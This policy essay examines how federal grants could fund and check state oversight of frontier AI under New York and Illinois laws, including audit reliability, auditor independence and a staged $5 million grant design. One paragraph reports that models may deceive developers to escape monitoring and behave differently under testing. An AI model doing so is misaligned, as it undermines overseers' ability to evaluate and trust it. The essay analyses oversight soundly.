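Under these laws, large developers must normally send New York and Illinois a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, and the states need people with the technical skill to read these summaries. A federal grant could pay for those readers, a secure filing system and outside experts to check whether an audit's conclusions follow from its evidence. As a condition of the grant, the federal government could also ask for copies of incident reports. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed exempts these reports from public records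 requests but lets officials send them to the federal government.

### Paying companies to obey the law

A grant that paid developers to write their frameworks or hire their auditors would mostly pay for work the law already requires. A company with $500 million in revenue that faces a $1 million fine will usually do the work anyway, so the grant would replace the company's money, just as it can replace a state's. Some developers don't seem worried about the cost. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

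A federal grant to a state office can also subsidize developers. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them. If the Illinois office cost $3 million a year and a federal grant covered $2 million of it, the developers' fees could fall from $3 million to $1 million with no increase in oversight. The grant agreement should require the state to keep collecting the fees it would have charged without the grant, and limit the federal money to additional work.

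Public money is easier to justify where companies have little reason to act on their own. No single developer gains much by publishing a test that every county could use, and none has a duty to check the software that a small town buys. A grant could also bring forward some of the benefits of the Illinois law. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. A federal agency could pay part of the cost if the developer agreed to publish the auditor's methods, so that other auditors could use them a year before the first compulsory reports. Without the grant, the developer might still hold a trial audit, but it would probably keep the results private.

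The agreement should also name the work it pays for rather than the state law that requires it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block much of what these three laws require, so a grant that paid only for "compliance with the Illinois act" could lose its purpose before it ended.

### How far to trust an audit or evaluation

Little direct evidence exists on how reliable frontier safety audits are, because no state has yet received one under a mandatory scheme. Legislators have also disagreed on whether to require them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the research institute CSIS, reports that California added a requirement to hire outside evaluators to its bill in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. New York dropped a similar requirement after strong opposition.

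An AI audit also requires harder judgments than a financial audit. It has to assess claims about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and he suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His members would face the audits, but his concern is reasonable, because Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and no settled standard exists for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

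An accurate audit can also provide little evidence about safety. An Illinois developer writes its own framework and risk thresholds, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially complied with the act, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan could pass. The FRONTIER Act would also have auditors judge the very largest developers' safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions. A grant condition works better with a narrower question, such as whether a listed attack succeeds against a particular system.

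Some models may also behave differently during testing. New York and Illinois count it as a critical incident if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. A model that can deceive its developer can probably deceive a state auditor, who knows it less well. A clean test result for a frontier model is therefore weaker evidence than one for a simple chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

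Tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS judged that the model had crossed a threshold that existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate. By June the White House had set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine models before release. Any list of cybersecurity tests in a three-year grant signed that January would probably have been outdated within months. The Federation of American Scientists also expects AI guidance to become outdated, and gives this as one reason to start with a small pilot.

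Legal requirements can change as fast as the technology. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A long grant to help companies meet the 2024 act would have paid for some work the state no longer required.

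### Updating the standard during a grant

A court will not hold a state to a term the state could not have known about when it accepted the money, so an agency can't simply promise to send new tests later. The agency can instead separate the permanent terms from those that will change. The agreement would state the purpose, the amounts and the right to inspect, and a dated annex would list the exact tests, the number of attempts and the format of the results.

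Each July the agency would publish the next year's annex, and each state would have until October to accept it. The new annex would apply only to money the state had not yet accepted. A state that declined would finish its current work under the old annex, keep what it had earned and leave without penalty. States would not have a real choice if leaving meant repaying earlier installments.

Congress would have to authorize the annexes and name the subjects they may cover. An agency could then replace an old method of extracting private records from a chatbot with a better one, but it could not use an annex to demand the repeal of a state law. The Illinois Senate text similarly lets a developer choose to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard and revoke that choice later. The state would update its guidance if the federal standard stopped being equivalent.

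Yearly changes to the tests make results harder to compare. If a state's failure rate rises from 2 percent to 6 percent, its systems may have become worse or the new test may be harder. To tell which, the state should run both the old and new tests on a few systems in the first year of each annex. When someone discovers a serious new attack mid-year, the agency can offer a voluntary supplement, say $50,000, to test for it immediately, and add the test to the next annex.

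### Who could check the work

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the strongest technical position. It was created in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. But National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes these agreements as voluntary and concentrated on national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants the center to focus on standards. The center could best support a grant to states by writing the tests and repeating a small sample of them.

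State offices have legal powers over local agencies. New York is placing its new AI office in its financial regulator, which DWT describes as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. An office like this could check a city's tests, but it should not be the only body checking a grant that its own state receives.

Peer review, in which testers from one state repeat another state's tests, costs little and spreads good methods. But reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will review them next year. The agency could assign reviewers by lottery and hide a few known faults in the files, so that a reviewer who missed most of them would lose credibility.

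Independent auditors can handle more work than any of these, but the body under audit usually chooses and pays them. Representative Doug Fiefia told the panel that Utah legislators are considering how to handle this conflict of interest. The Illinois Senate text bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bars developers from tying payment to the result, but the developer still decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year.

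Contract renewal can be worth more to an auditor than the current fee. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from a state and hopes for four more years of work, worth $800,000. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $400,000 on average, twice the fee for the audit.

Licensing also puts pressure on auditors. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, praises it for setting one public standard, letting licensed verifiers compete on methods, and allowing the government to revoke a license when a verifier's work fails. The June draft that preceded the act listed obsolete methods and failures of independence as grounds for revocation, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The act would also require GAO to report every year on verifiers' independence from the industry. States have moved more slowly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking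 the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Virginia's new law on verifiers imposes no requirements.

A grant offers a simpler solution because the funder controls the money. The agency can assign each state an auditor by lottery from an approved list and pay the fee out of the grant before the state receives the rest. The state could reject an auditor only for a stated conflict. The auditor would then depend on the agency for future work, which is a smaller problem, though agencies also want to report success. Publishing the audits would let outsiders judge whether the agency had favored lenient firms.

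### A $5 million agreement

A single two-year agreement can combine these pieces. In this example, a federal agency gives a hypothetical state $5 million to test the AI systems that state and local agencies use and to fix faults that could expose private records, wrongly deny people services or let outsiders take control. The state must spend at least $3 million on testing and may spend no more than $750,000 on buying or installing AI. Congress would authorize the staged payments and inspections in the law, so that no state could argue that the agency had added them on its own.

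The spending floor covers particular staff and contracts. This state spent an average of $1 million a year on them in the three years before Congress introduced the bill, so it must keep spending at least that much of its own money each year, adjusted for inflation. A state that had spent nothing would have no floor.

The agency pays in four stages. The Federation's pilots would also have states report four times, but here the agency releases money only after seeing evidence that an outsider can check.

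| Payment | When | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | At signing | List of existing staff and contracts, work plan, written consent to federal inspection |
| $1.25 million | Month 6 | Inventory of AI systems, checked against 20 random purchases; testers hired or under contract |
| $1.75 million | Month 14 | Full records of tests on ten systems; federal testers' repeat of two |
| $1 million | Month 22 | Published repairs and repeat tests, or a decision to stop using the system |

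The state picks five of the ten systems and the agency picks the other five from the inventory. After the state files its results, the agency chooses two of the ten systems at random and sends federal testers to repeat the tests. If the state had invented half of its results, the two chosen would include at least one invented result 78 percent of the time. If it had invented only one, the chance would be 20 percent.

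Remedies match the severity of the failure. Late evidence delays a payment but doesn't reduce it. If the federal testers can't reproduce a result, the state repeats the test at its own cost and the agency draws two more systems to test. If the state falls below its spending floor, the agency cuts the next payment by the amount of the shortfall. Invented results end the grant, and the state repays what it claimed for them. A finding that a system is dangerous never costs the state money. If the agency doesn't respond to evidence within 45 days, the state automatically receives half of the payment.

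### Three states sign it

A state that wants to comply should receive the whole $5 million, as long as the agency allows for chance. AI systems often give different answers to the same question. If the state found 5 leaks in 500 attempts and the federal testers found 9, chance could easily explain the gap, but it could not plausibly explain a federal count of 25. The annex has to specify in advance how large a difference counts as a failure, or an honest state could lose money by chance.

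A state that only wants the cash can take the first $1 million and do little, but the agency risks no more than that before it sees any evidence. Relabeling old contracts won't help the state much because the floor already lists them. If the state invents five of its ten tests, it saves $1 million at $200,000 a test. If the federal testers always recognize an invented test and the agency always acts, the state has a 78 percent chance of having to repay the first $1 million and losing the remaining $2.75 million. Cheating then loses the state money on average if the last two payments are worth more than about $290,000 to it after it has paid for the work. If the agency acts only half the time, they would have to be worth about $1.6 million. The agreement therefore depends heavily on the agency's willingness to use its remedies, which LEAA lacked.

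A safer option for the cash-seeking state is to do the required tests properly and quietly cut its own spending on related work that the floor doesn't list, such as general computer security. The agreement would still have paid for ten real tests, but the net gain to public safety would be smaller than one would expect from $5 million.

The hardest case is a state with no testers on staff. Its technology office may need a year to hire one, so it would miss the month 6 deadline and be left with only $1 million, even though its systems may be the riskiest of the three. The agreement should let the state use the first payment to pay for testers from a university or another state, and give it one six-month extension. The state could also start with five systems and a smaller grant.

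A state that mainly wants the money could also claim to have no staff. The agency can ask for job advertisements, salary offers and refusals as evidence, and it would send no more money during the extension, so a false claim would gain the state only time. But the agency would have to accept that some of its first payments to understaffed states will produce nothing. If it didn't, the money would go mainly to states that already knew how to test AI.
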